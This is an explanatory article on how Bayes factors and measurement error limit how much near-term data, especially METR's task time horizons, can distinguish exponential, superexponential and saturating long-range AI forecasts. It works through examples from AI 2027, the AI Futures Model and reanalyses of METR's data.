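# Why near-term evidence barely separates rival long-range models of AI

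## How does evidence shift belief between two forecasting models?

Long-range models of AI are quantitative models or explicit scenarios that forecast artificial intelligence a decade or more ahead. Forecasters mostly use them to estimate when, if ever, transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasts differ greatly. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that automate AI research and overtake human experts within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the two "starkly contrasting views".

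Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 in 2027, so people look at interim observations, which are data that arrive before the outcome the models disagree about, such as test scores, company revenue and measured speed-ups in research. But models with opposite conclusions about the 2030s often predict nearly the same interim observations. When they do, the observations should shift belief between the models only a little, and a forecaster can work out how much with a short calculation.

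### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a forecaster thinks that one of two models, A or B, is right but does not know which. Her prior odds are the probability she gives A divided by the probability she gives B before she sees new data. If she finds them equally plausible, the odds are 1:1. If she gives A a 75% chance, they are 3:1. Her posterior odds are the same ratio after she sees the data.

The likelihood of an observation under a model is the probability that the observation would occur if the model were true. (It is easy to confuse this with the probability that the model is true given the observation, which is what the forecaster wants to end up with.) Dividing the likelihood under A by the likelihood under B gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then comes down to one multiplication:

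posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening next year under model A and a 40% chance under model B, and a forecaster starts out thinking the two models equally likely. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and her probability for model A rises to 60%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40/60 and her probability for model A falls to 40%. Either way, a year of waiting moves her by only ten percentage points, although the models differed by twenty on the event.

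When an event occurs, the odds between models A and B change only by the ratio of its probabilities under each, however striking the event is. An event with a 95% chance under A and a 93% chance under B multiplies the odds in favor of A by 1.02 if it happens. An unlikely event can shift the odds more. If its chance is 6% under A and 1% under B, its occurrence multiplies the odds by six, though its failure to occur shifts them by only about 5%.

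*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) points out that the multiplier is also the same whatever odds the forecaster starts from. This explains why the same news can change some people's views sharply and leave others' unchanged. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its estimate of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's best guess as Anthropic improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the report moved many readers towards shorter timelines but moved him only slightly, because he had already made his major updates.

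Suppose (the number is invented) that METR's finding was four times as probable under a fast model as under a slow one. A reader who gave the fast model 20% beforehand goes from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, which is 50%. A reader who gave it 90% goes from 9:1 to 36:1, which is 97%. The evidence was equally strong for both readers, but the first moved thirty points and the second seven. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who made a major update must have estimated badly before. The arithmetic alone doesn't show that, since a reader with good reasons for 20% should end up at 50%. His argument depends on the claim that people inside the laboratories had been describing the same thing for months, so 20% was already too low.

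A likelihood also has to account for the possibility that the observation is wrong. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An outside reader therefore has to estimate the probability that METR would reach this conclusion if the speed-up were small. Any doubt about METR's judgement raises that probability and moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

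### Bits, and how much counts as a lot

Ratios multiply, so it is easier to take their base-2 logarithms and add them up as bits of evidence. A ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits and 8 is three. Starting from even odds, one bit raises a forecaster's confidence in the favored model to 67%, three bits to 89% and ten bits to 99.9%. The 60/40 event provides 0.58 bits.

Kass and Raftery offer a scale for judging such numbers. The bits and the last column are simple arithmetic. The last column gives the number of 60/40 events in a row that would have to come out in A's favour.

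| Ratio | Bits | Kass and Raftery's description | 60/40 events in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 1.6 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 |
| 3 to 20 | 1.6 to 4.3 | Positive | 3 |
| 20 to 150 | 4.3 to 7.2 | Strong | 8 |
| Over 150 | Over 7.2 | Very strong | 13 |

The cut-offs are conventions. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose scale Kass and Raftery adapted, set the threshold for strong evidence at 10 and for decisive evidence at 100. Kass and Raftery call such categories a rough description of scientific standards, and they mention an argument that forensic evidence should bring the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1 if it is the only basis for a conviction. Someone deciding whether to slow down an AI project may reasonably act on a ratio of 3. The scale is still useful for judging how much weight to give a single year's news.

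Asking many small questions separates two models much less than multiplying the odds suggests, partly because the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent given each model. Ten independent 60/40 events that all happen multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, which takes even odds to about 58:1, or 98%. If the events share a cause, such as one burst of investment that brings about all ten, they may be worth little more than a single event, and the ratio stays near 1.5.

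The other reason is that even if model A is true, only about six of the ten events should happen, and the probability of all ten happening is 0.6%. Each of the four misses cancels a hit, which leaves two hits and a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Kass and Raftery would still call that not worth more than a bare mention. On average, each question of this kind yields about 0.12 bits in favour of the true model, so a forecaster needs about 37 independent questions before the expected total reaches the threshold for strong evidence.

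### Unknown numbers and unknown mechanisms

In the example, each model had a single fixed probability. Real models contain unknown quantities, and forecasters have to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is about the values in a model, such as whether some measure of AI ability doubles every four months or every seven. Structural uncertainty is about the model's equations and mechanisms, such as whether the doubling time stays constant (exponential growth), the doubling time shrinks (superexponential growth), or growth levels off (saturating growth). The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 100% as long as the last is an ordinary exponential.

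When a model has unknown parameters, its likelihood, the probability it gives the data, depends on their values. To compute a Bayes factor, the forecaster averages each model's likelihood over its possible parameter values, weighting each value by how plausible it seemed beforehand, and then takes the ratio of the two averages. Kass and Raftery note that the Bayes factor equals the plain likelihood ratio when neither model has free parameters.

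Suppose model A includes a feedback effect that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The event has an 80% chance if the effect is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, so A gives it a 60% chance overall. Model B gives it 40%, so if the event happens, the Bayes factor is 1.5 in favor of A, as before. Using only the strong version after seeing the event would give a ratio of 80/40, or 2, which overstates the evidence for A because the strength was chosen to fit the outcome. Within A, the event raises the probability of the strong version from 50% to 67%.

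Averaging requires someone to state beforehand how plausible each parameter value is. Kass and Raftery see this as good because it lets outside knowledge in, and bad because the weights are hard to set where such knowledge is missing. For AI forecasts it is usually missing. However, the Bayes factor can also be interpreted without believing that either model is true. In this interpretation, each model's user predicts the observations one at a time, using only the data so far, and scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The difference between the two total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

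Uncertainty about a single parameter can shift a forecast by two decades. In a note that METR published nine months after its first paper on AI task length, one of the paper's main researchers discusses a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One parameter in the model sets how quickly successive doublings of task length get easier. Plausible changes to it move the arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

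Structural uncertainty is harder to see because a forecaster can vary every number in one set of equations without noticing that other equations might fit as well. Kass and Raftery give an example from a study of whether Irish pupils in vocational schools dropped out earlier than comparable pupils in academic ones. Several curves could be used to turn a pupil's circumstances into a probability of staying in school. The data did not clearly distinguish between the curves, yet the curves led to very different results. Long-range AI forecasters have the same problem, and their question also lies outside the range of the data.

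### The kinds of long-range model

The structures that forecasters use for AI fall into roughly four families.

Trend extrapolation takes a series that has grown steadily and continues it. One such projection is that, if the trend holds, AI systems in 2030 will manage tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The researcher who wrote the METR note regards this as a main result of the original paper. Such an extrapolation does not explain why the trend exists, so a forecaster cannot use it to tell when the trend is about to break.

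In models with a research feedback loop, AI progress is one cause of further AI progress. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". AI systems do part of the research, so the next system arrives sooner and does a larger part, and the one after that arrives sooner still. *AI 2027* and the later AI Futures Model both work this way, and a researcher at METR (2026) has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Whether the loop produces runaway growth or fizzles out depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find and on how much the work depends on things AI can't speed up, such as the supply of chips.

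In models where slow adoption sets the pace, the state of the technology matters less than how quickly firms, regulators and customers adapt to it. *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of this view. The choice of model also affects what people count as evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people on his side, the "normal technology" side, prefer to look at market indicators, while their opponents listen to people who work in the industry.

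In saturating models, growth slows and stops at some ceiling because money, data or computing power runs short. The result is an S-shaped curve whose early part looks much like an exponential.

These families of models can overlap. Someone who believes in both a strong research loop and slow adoption can expect years of startling advances in laboratories alongside weak economic growth.

### The time horizon

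All of these models need past data to start from, and METR's series has become the standard choice. As Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, AI systems soon learn to ace any given test, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the scores on the two aren't comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line through them. METR avoided this problem by grading tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

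The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the steps. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve for the probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

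log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects how able the system is and β how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). The horizon is about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate.

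An AI system's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the system can work unattended. Systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026.

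The series appeals to forecasters because it runs back to 2019 in a single unit with an obvious meaning. Anyone can picture an AI system that does a month's work. METR's method also doesn't assume any particular kind of growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the rise over time is an empirical finding.

Many forecasts start from this one series, so they share its faults. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that *AI 2027* and other well-known takeoff forecasts draw on the same concept and data, which he argues are misleading about real work. He calculates that AI systems inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, while an extrapolation from METR's results gives a figure 33 times as long. The contrast is smaller at lower reliability. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed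 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If Naam is right about the size of the gap, a new point on METR's chart could fit a model perfectly and still be poor evidence for what that model implies about the world.

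## Why do models that disagree about the 2030s predict nearly the same next year?

Even if METR's chart measured exactly what forecasters care about, next year's points on it would often do little to separate rival long-range models, for four reasons. Forecasters fit their models to the same historical data. Smooth curves with the same level and growth rate today diverge slowly. After a surprise, a forecaster can usually adjust a flexible model instead of abandoning it. And some models' predictions differ from their rivals' only after AI crosses a threshold, such as the automation of AI research.

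### A shared past

People who build long-range models usually choose parameter values that make the model reproduce what has already happened, including today's growth rate. So models that differ in other ways tend to agree about how good AI is now and how fast it is improving.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expresses AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It chooses the conversion so that its model matches the index's current value, 161, and current growth, 15 points a year. Any rival model that starts from the same two numbers will forecast about 176 a year later, unless it predicts a change in growth within that year.

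Modellers also borrow from each other. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes its parameter values as educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around. Agreement between two such models about 2027 is weak evidence that either is right, because they may have drawn their values from the same sources.

People can still fit different kinds of curve to the same past data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) took the series that METR extends as an exponential and fitted a curve that levels off. They conclude that data alone can't rule out either curve.

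### Curves that share a level and a slope

Time horizons are easiest to compare on a scale that counts doublings, where exponential growth is a straight line. Near the present, any smooth curve on that scale looks like this:

doublings after t months = a + bt + ½ct² + smaller terms

Each model's curve, measured in doublings, is a + bt + ½ct² after t months, where a is today's level, b is the slope (doublings per month) and c is the curvature, or how fast the slope is changing. Exponential growth has c = 0, superexponential growth has a positive c and saturating growth has a negative c. If two models share a and b, the gap between them is half the difference in curvature times t². Two models that are five doublings apart after five years, a factor of 32, are therefore only about a fifth of a doubling apart after one year, a difference of about 15%.

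A very small curvature can still decide where a curve ends up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, looks at the equation that economists often use for AI that improves AI:

rate of change of A = k × Aʳ

Suppose ability A grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, where r sets how strongly present ability feeds into further growth. At r = 1 growth is exponential. At r = 1.001 the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and at r = 0.999 it grows more slowly than an exponential. If all three curves start at 1 and k is 1, then by the time the exponential has grown 22,000-fold, the r = 1.001 curve is only 5% above it and the r = 0.999 curve 5% below. Ord concludes that near such borderlines it will be extremely hard to determine future behaviour from measurements, because measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

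Curves that level off are hard to spot for the same reason. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, reaches its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at half its ceiling. If the logistic started far below its ceiling, the exponential it first followed would have reached that ceiling by then. So at the inflection point, when saturation has plainly begun, the logistic is only one doubling below the exponential.

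### Adjusting a model after a surprise

When a model's forecast is off by a modest amount, the forecaster usually keeps the model and changes one of its parameter values. This is often the right thing to do, but it means she learns about the parameter and very little about the model's structure.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI coding ability improved faster over the winter than the group expected. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon (at 80% reliability) that he thinks an "automated coder" needs, from three years to one. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's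 median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Although these are big changes for one quarter, the new data did little to test whether the group's model has the right equations.

The time horizon has grown faster since 2024 than it did before, and this surprise fits two incompatible explanations. Kokotajlo considers both in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). One is that the trend is superexponential, and the speed-up is an early sign of horizons shooting towards infinity. The other is that in 2024 companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep raising it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so growth should fall back towards its old rate. He leaned towards the second explanation because other benchmarks had sped up too, including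 ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially.

Both explanations predict the speed-up that had already happened, so it doesn't help much in deciding which is right. Only the reinforcement-learning explanation implies that a slowdown will follow. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Three months later the AI Futures Project reported that new systems had continued the fast trend. That is some evidence against an early slowdown, but the reinforcement-learning explanation could still be right if companies haven't yet run out of room to scale up that kind of training.

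The averaging in a Bayes factor penalises a model that could have fit a slowdown as easily as a speed-up, because that model assigned less probability to whichever one happened than a model that specifically predicted it. Comparing the models' best fits after the event leaves out this penalty.

Changes to a model's structure can also shift its forecast more than new data does. Between April and December 2025, the median date for full automation of coding in the AI Futures Project's model moved three to five years later. The group says better modelling changed its views more than the new evidence did. For example, the new model includes diminishing returns in software research, which the old one left out by mistake, and no benchmark result had exposed the error.

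### Models that change course at a threshold

A model with a research feedback loop can forecast an explosion in the 2030s and an ordinary year in 2027, because the loop has very little effect while AI does only a small part of the research.

METR's simpler model implies that AI has sped up research only a little so far. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, and their labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much. The model then raises that figure to a power, α, because extra labour brings diminishing returns. METR assumes that α is between 0.1 and 0.35 and that f was between a quarter and a half in January 2026.

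| Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | Labour multiplier | Boost to the pace of software progress (α = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.3 | 6% |
| 50% | 2 | 15% |
| 90% | 10 | 58% |
| 99% | 100 | 151% |

At the start of 2026, the loop was adding perhaps 6% to 15% to the pace of software progress in this model. Kokotajlo's revision of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 amounts to a pace 38% faster, so ordinary uncertainty about the trend was larger than the whole difference between a model with a loop and one without. The note's author would have liked to check his model against data from before 2026, but he thinks that is probably not feasible because there was minimal automation before 2025.

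In the extreme case, rival models make identical predictions up to a threshold, so every observation before it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and can't shift the odds between them. Models that disagree about what happens after AI takes over AI research altogether come close to this case. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, AI systems that improve only in research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) then double their contribution faster and faster, while in the other 62% each doubling takes longer than the last. Kokotajlo didn't expect much empirical evidence on this within a year and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more.

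The likelihood ratio in that case isn't quite 1, because the model links the stages. Its builders assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably will too, so fast progress now makes a later explosion somewhat more likely. That link is itself a structural assumption, and Kokotajlo has doubts about it because a later takeoff would have far more computing power to draw on.

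Ord's paper explains why a growth curve may hold for only one phase. He takes seriously the fact that improvement comes in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each AI system before it can help with the next. He calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and he sketches an explosion that goes through several phases:

- Humans do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
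- AI does more and more of it, so the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential.
- The generation time reaches a floor, because some steps can't go any faster, and growth settles into a new and much quicker exponential.
- Ability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

An exponential would fit the first and third of these phases well, with different slopes, and a superexponential would fit the second. A forecaster can learn little about how long a phase will last from how well a curve fits it.

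Ord proves that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if loops shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and ability keeps rising without limit. Suppose the first loop takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If the halving continues, all the remaining loops fit into another six months. If no loop can take less than six months, ability cannot reach infinity at a finite date. The data from the first three loops are the same in both cases.

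Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from local measurements, because faster growth in one stretch can make up for slower growth in another. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence. If each improvement in AI makes the next proportional improvement come faster, that is a reason to expect an explosion, but the pattern could stop. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure never reaches infinity, even though the curve looks as if it will.

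Models in which AI progress eventually levels off can also predict rapid growth until then. Ge and colleagues describe AI progress as a product of several technologies, each of which grows and then levels off, such as larger base models followed by training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that if the levelling-off points are evenly spaced, the total keeps growing rapidly until the last technology levels off. On this account, the long exponential came from a series of breakthroughs, and whether it continues depends on another one. This year's scores mostly reflect technologies that already exist, so they provide little evidence about whether another breakthrough will come.

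How much this matters depends on how near the threshold is. The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project includes a simple model that tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. With those values, uplift passes 6 within a year and reaches 20 in about 21 months. A model without the feedback loop predicts no such rise, so good measurements of uplift would soon distinguish the two. Current measurements are poor, and the estimates Kokotajlo cites range from 1.04, in a METR study with known selection problems, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

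### How much evidence a gap provides

The size of the gap between two forecasts matters only in relation to the measurement error. Suppose model 1 predicts the value m₁ and model 2 predicts m₂, and that the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation σ under both. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a reading y is then a constant minus (y − m)²/2σ². The constants cancel when one model's logarithm is subtracted from the other's:

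log likelihood ratio = [(y − m₂)² − (y − m₁)²] / 2σ²

If model 1 is true, then y is m₁ plus an error e. Write d for the gap, m₁ − m₂. The top line becomes (d + e)² − e², which is d² + 2de. The error averages out to zero, so the second term vanishes on average:

expected log likelihood ratio = d² / 2σ²

The logarithm is natural, and dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits. A gap as large as the error gives a logarithm of 0.5, or a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If the gap is a tenth of the error, the ratio is 1.005, which is practically no evidence. If the gap is three times the error, the ratio is 90.

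This is a special case of a general result. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) states as a theorem that the average information for telling a true hypothesis from a false one equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence can depend on which hypothesis is true, and *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) suggests averaging its two possible values if nobody knows. For normal errors with equal variance, both values are d²/2σ², so averaging is unnecessary.

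If the errors are independent, the expected evidence from successive readings adds up. The gap between two curves that start with the same level and slope grows roughly as t², so the evidence in each reading grows roughly as t⁴. The total over regular readings grows as about t⁵, so waiting twice as long gives about 32 times as much evidence. Most of the evidence about curvature in a series therefore comes from its last few readings.

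### Two curves, worked through

Curve E is exponential and doubles every four months. Curve S is superexponential. Its first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 10% reduction comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion paper to *AI 2027*, which assumed it for superexponential growth. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45%, and growth with lengthening doubling times 10%.

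The doubling times on S are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months. After that the horizon is infinite. This sounds absurd, but Ord points out that a time horizon is something like a mean time between failures. An infinite one would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, and such a system could still lack other abilities. The number of doublings on S after t months is

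log(1 − t/40) / log 0.9

Suppose METR publishes a reading every two months with a standard error of one doubling, and both curves start at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That standard error is realistic because the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is a little under one doubling.

| Months | E, hours | S, hours | S divided by E | Expected evidence for S, E fixed | Evidence for S, E refitted |
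| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 34 | 35 | 1.03 | 1.0 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 12 | 96 | 125 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 18 | 272 | 613 | 2.3 | 3.8 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 24 | 768 | 4,979 | 6.5 | 4,300 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

The ratios in the fifth column assume that S is true and that E's level and slope were fixed in advance. Each is the exponential of half the sum of the squared gaps, in doublings, across the readings. After a year the squares add up to 0.217, so the expected log likelihood ratio is 0.109 and the ratio is 1.1 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would typically end the year at 53% for S. Because individual readings scatter, there is a 41% chance that the year's data will favour E, although E is false.

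After two years the squares add up to 16.7 and the ratio is about 4,300 to 1. On the logarithmic scale, that is 77 times as much evidence as after one year. This exceeds the rough factor of 32 mainly because S's curvature increases as it nears month 40. The final reading alone is worth 38 to 1. A forecaster with two such models, each with its numbers written down, can learn almost nothing about which is right in the first year and then enough to decide between them in the second.

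The last column shows the evidence when E's supporter may choose a new level and slope after seeing the data, using noiseless readings that lie exactly on S. The best straight line through two years of these readings starts at 7.4 hours instead of 12 and doubles every 2.7 months instead of every 4. It never misses S by more than 0.6 of a doubling, which is less than the error in one reading, and the evidence against it is only 1.7 to 1. Most of the drop in evidence comes from changing the slope, because even if E keeps its starting level and changes only its slope, the evidence against it is at most 3.3 to 1. With real, noisy readings, the refitted line would also follow some of the noise, so a fair comparison would have to give S the same freedom or average over parameters, as a Bayes factor does. For planning experiments, *KL-optimum designs* (2012) defines a measure that allows for refitting,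 the smallest divergence that remains when the rival model takes its best parameter values.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes only 3% less, S becomes infinite at 133 months, nearly eight years later than in the 10% case. After two years S is only 1.4 times as high as E, and the expected evidence is about 1.4 to 1 even if E is not refitted at all. In about a third of cases the data would favour the wrong curve. Two years of METR's readings therefore couldn't confirm or refute a forecast of mild superexponential growth, though such growth would matter a great deal for the 2030s.

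E can't refit as freely as the example suggests, because its line also has to fit past data. A line that doubles every 2.7 months would badly miss the early points in METR's series. But the slope has changed before. Lifland and Jurkovic cite a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the second figure is based on few data points. So someone who believes in exponential growth can reasonably say that the line sometimes bends when companies find a new way to train models, and that it has just bent again.

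The strength of this defence depends on how likely a bend seemed beforehand. Suppose E's supporter had given a 10% chance (an invented figure) to a change of slope during the two years. Even if all of that 10% had gone to the line that turned out to fit best, the evidence for S would be about 17 to 1. If it was spread over many possible slopes, as it should have been, the evidence for S would be stronger. The forecaster can't know whether 1.7, 17 or 4,300 to 1 applies to her unless she commits to a probability for the bend before the data arrive.

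The example also assumes that the errors are independent and constant, and both assumptions are doubtful. METR scores every system on the same suite of tasks, so if the suite overstates AI systems' abilities, it does so for all of them. An unknown shared error of this kind would cut the 4,300 to about 84. The assumption of constant error is a worse problem. When Ord wrote, METR's longest tasks took people 16 hours, and METR said it couldn't estimate horizons beyond that. Both curves in the example pass 16 hours within the first few months. METR has since added longer tasks, but by the end of the second year the curves reach 768 and 4,979 hours, or about five months and two and a half years of a person's work. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and time. He wrote that it might then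 be impossible to tell whether horizons were shooting up towards infinity or still growing at a steady exponential pace.

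## Can the data on task length tell one growth curve from another?

Curves E and S are hypothetical, but METR publishes its results, so anyone can fit rival curves to the real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, fits four growth curves to the results for every AI system in METR's newer task suite, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. All four match the past results about equally well, but they give very different dates for the same milestones.

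### An exam model for AI systems

METR works in two stages. It estimates a time horizon for each system and then draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, ordered by release date. The reanalysis does both at once with a method from educational testing, where examiners want to score pupils fairly although some questions are harder than others. An item response model estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In the version used here, the probability p that a system solves a task follows

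log(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. "What is 3 × 2?" has low discrimination because everyone gets it right.

Human times enter the reanalysis through b, the task's difficulty. METR's model treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis makes difficulty rise with the logarithm of the human time and adds a random amount for each task. This variation is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI system as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

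Ability is then a smooth curve in the release date, plus a random amount for each system. The four versions differ only in the curve. In the linear version, ability rises by the same amount every month, so the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic version adds acceleration, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially. In the power-law version, ability growth can speed up or slow down, and in the saturating version, ability follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that hold 95% of the model's probability.

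| Curve | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power-law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The AI Futures Project has used 125 years of human work as its model's marker for the automated coder, so the post tracks that threshold. The linear and quadratic curves reach it two and a half years apart on average. The saturating curve levels off long before reaching it, so a forecaster who considers saturation plausible has a much wider range of forecasts than one who doesn't. All the intervals are too narrow, as the author warns, because the model treats the human times as known exactly.

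### How close the fits are

The post compares the curves with a score called ELPD-LOO, which stands for expected log pointwise predictive density, leave-one-out. To compute it, a statistician removes one observation, fits the model to all the others and takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing one. Adding up these logarithms over every observation gives the score, and a higher score means better prediction of unseen data. The four curves score within about 6 points of each other. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, is 0.067 in every case. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25.)

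The author treats the four as tied despite the 6-point gap, which is the sum of many small differences that partly cancel and so has a sizeable standard error. The scale is a natural logarithm, so a gap of 6 corresponds to a ratio of about 400 to 1, which would be very strong evidence if it were a Bayes factor.

Leave-one-out is also a weak test of growth curves. If it leaves out GPT-5's result on one task, as is usual for such models, GPT-5's other results stay in the data and largely determine the estimate of its ability, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction. A harder test would hide every system released after some date and measure how well each curve predicts their results. The tied scores therefore show that the curves describe the existing systems equally well, but they are weaker evidence of how well each would have forecast the next system.

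In a more direct check in the post, the author also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the author's probability distribution for that date, so the likelihood ratio between any two plausible dates was near 1. However, when the author let the power-law curve bend either way, it bent upwards, which is evidence against slower-than-exponential growth within that family.

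### Whether older data would help

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range well. His objection was sensible, because curvature should be easier to detect in a longer series.

The author then merged METR's old and new data and refitted all the curves. The largest gap in ELPD-LOO fell to about 3 points, or roughly 20 to 1 at face value, and the Brier score was about 0.064. If the earlier gap had reflected a real difference between the curve shapes, more data should have widened it. The merged series also has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which no single smooth curve follows well. The author wanted to try two straight lines joined at the kink but didn't, and still thinks using only the newer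 data is probably better.

Whether the older data are useful for forecasting depends on what caused the kink. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post on the same series, estimates that growth is about tenfold a year now, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. This view implies a fifth shape, slow then fast then slow, and the points from 2019 to 2023 are little help in estimating when the fast stretch will end. For those who think one process has produced the whole series, the same points are the best evidence available.

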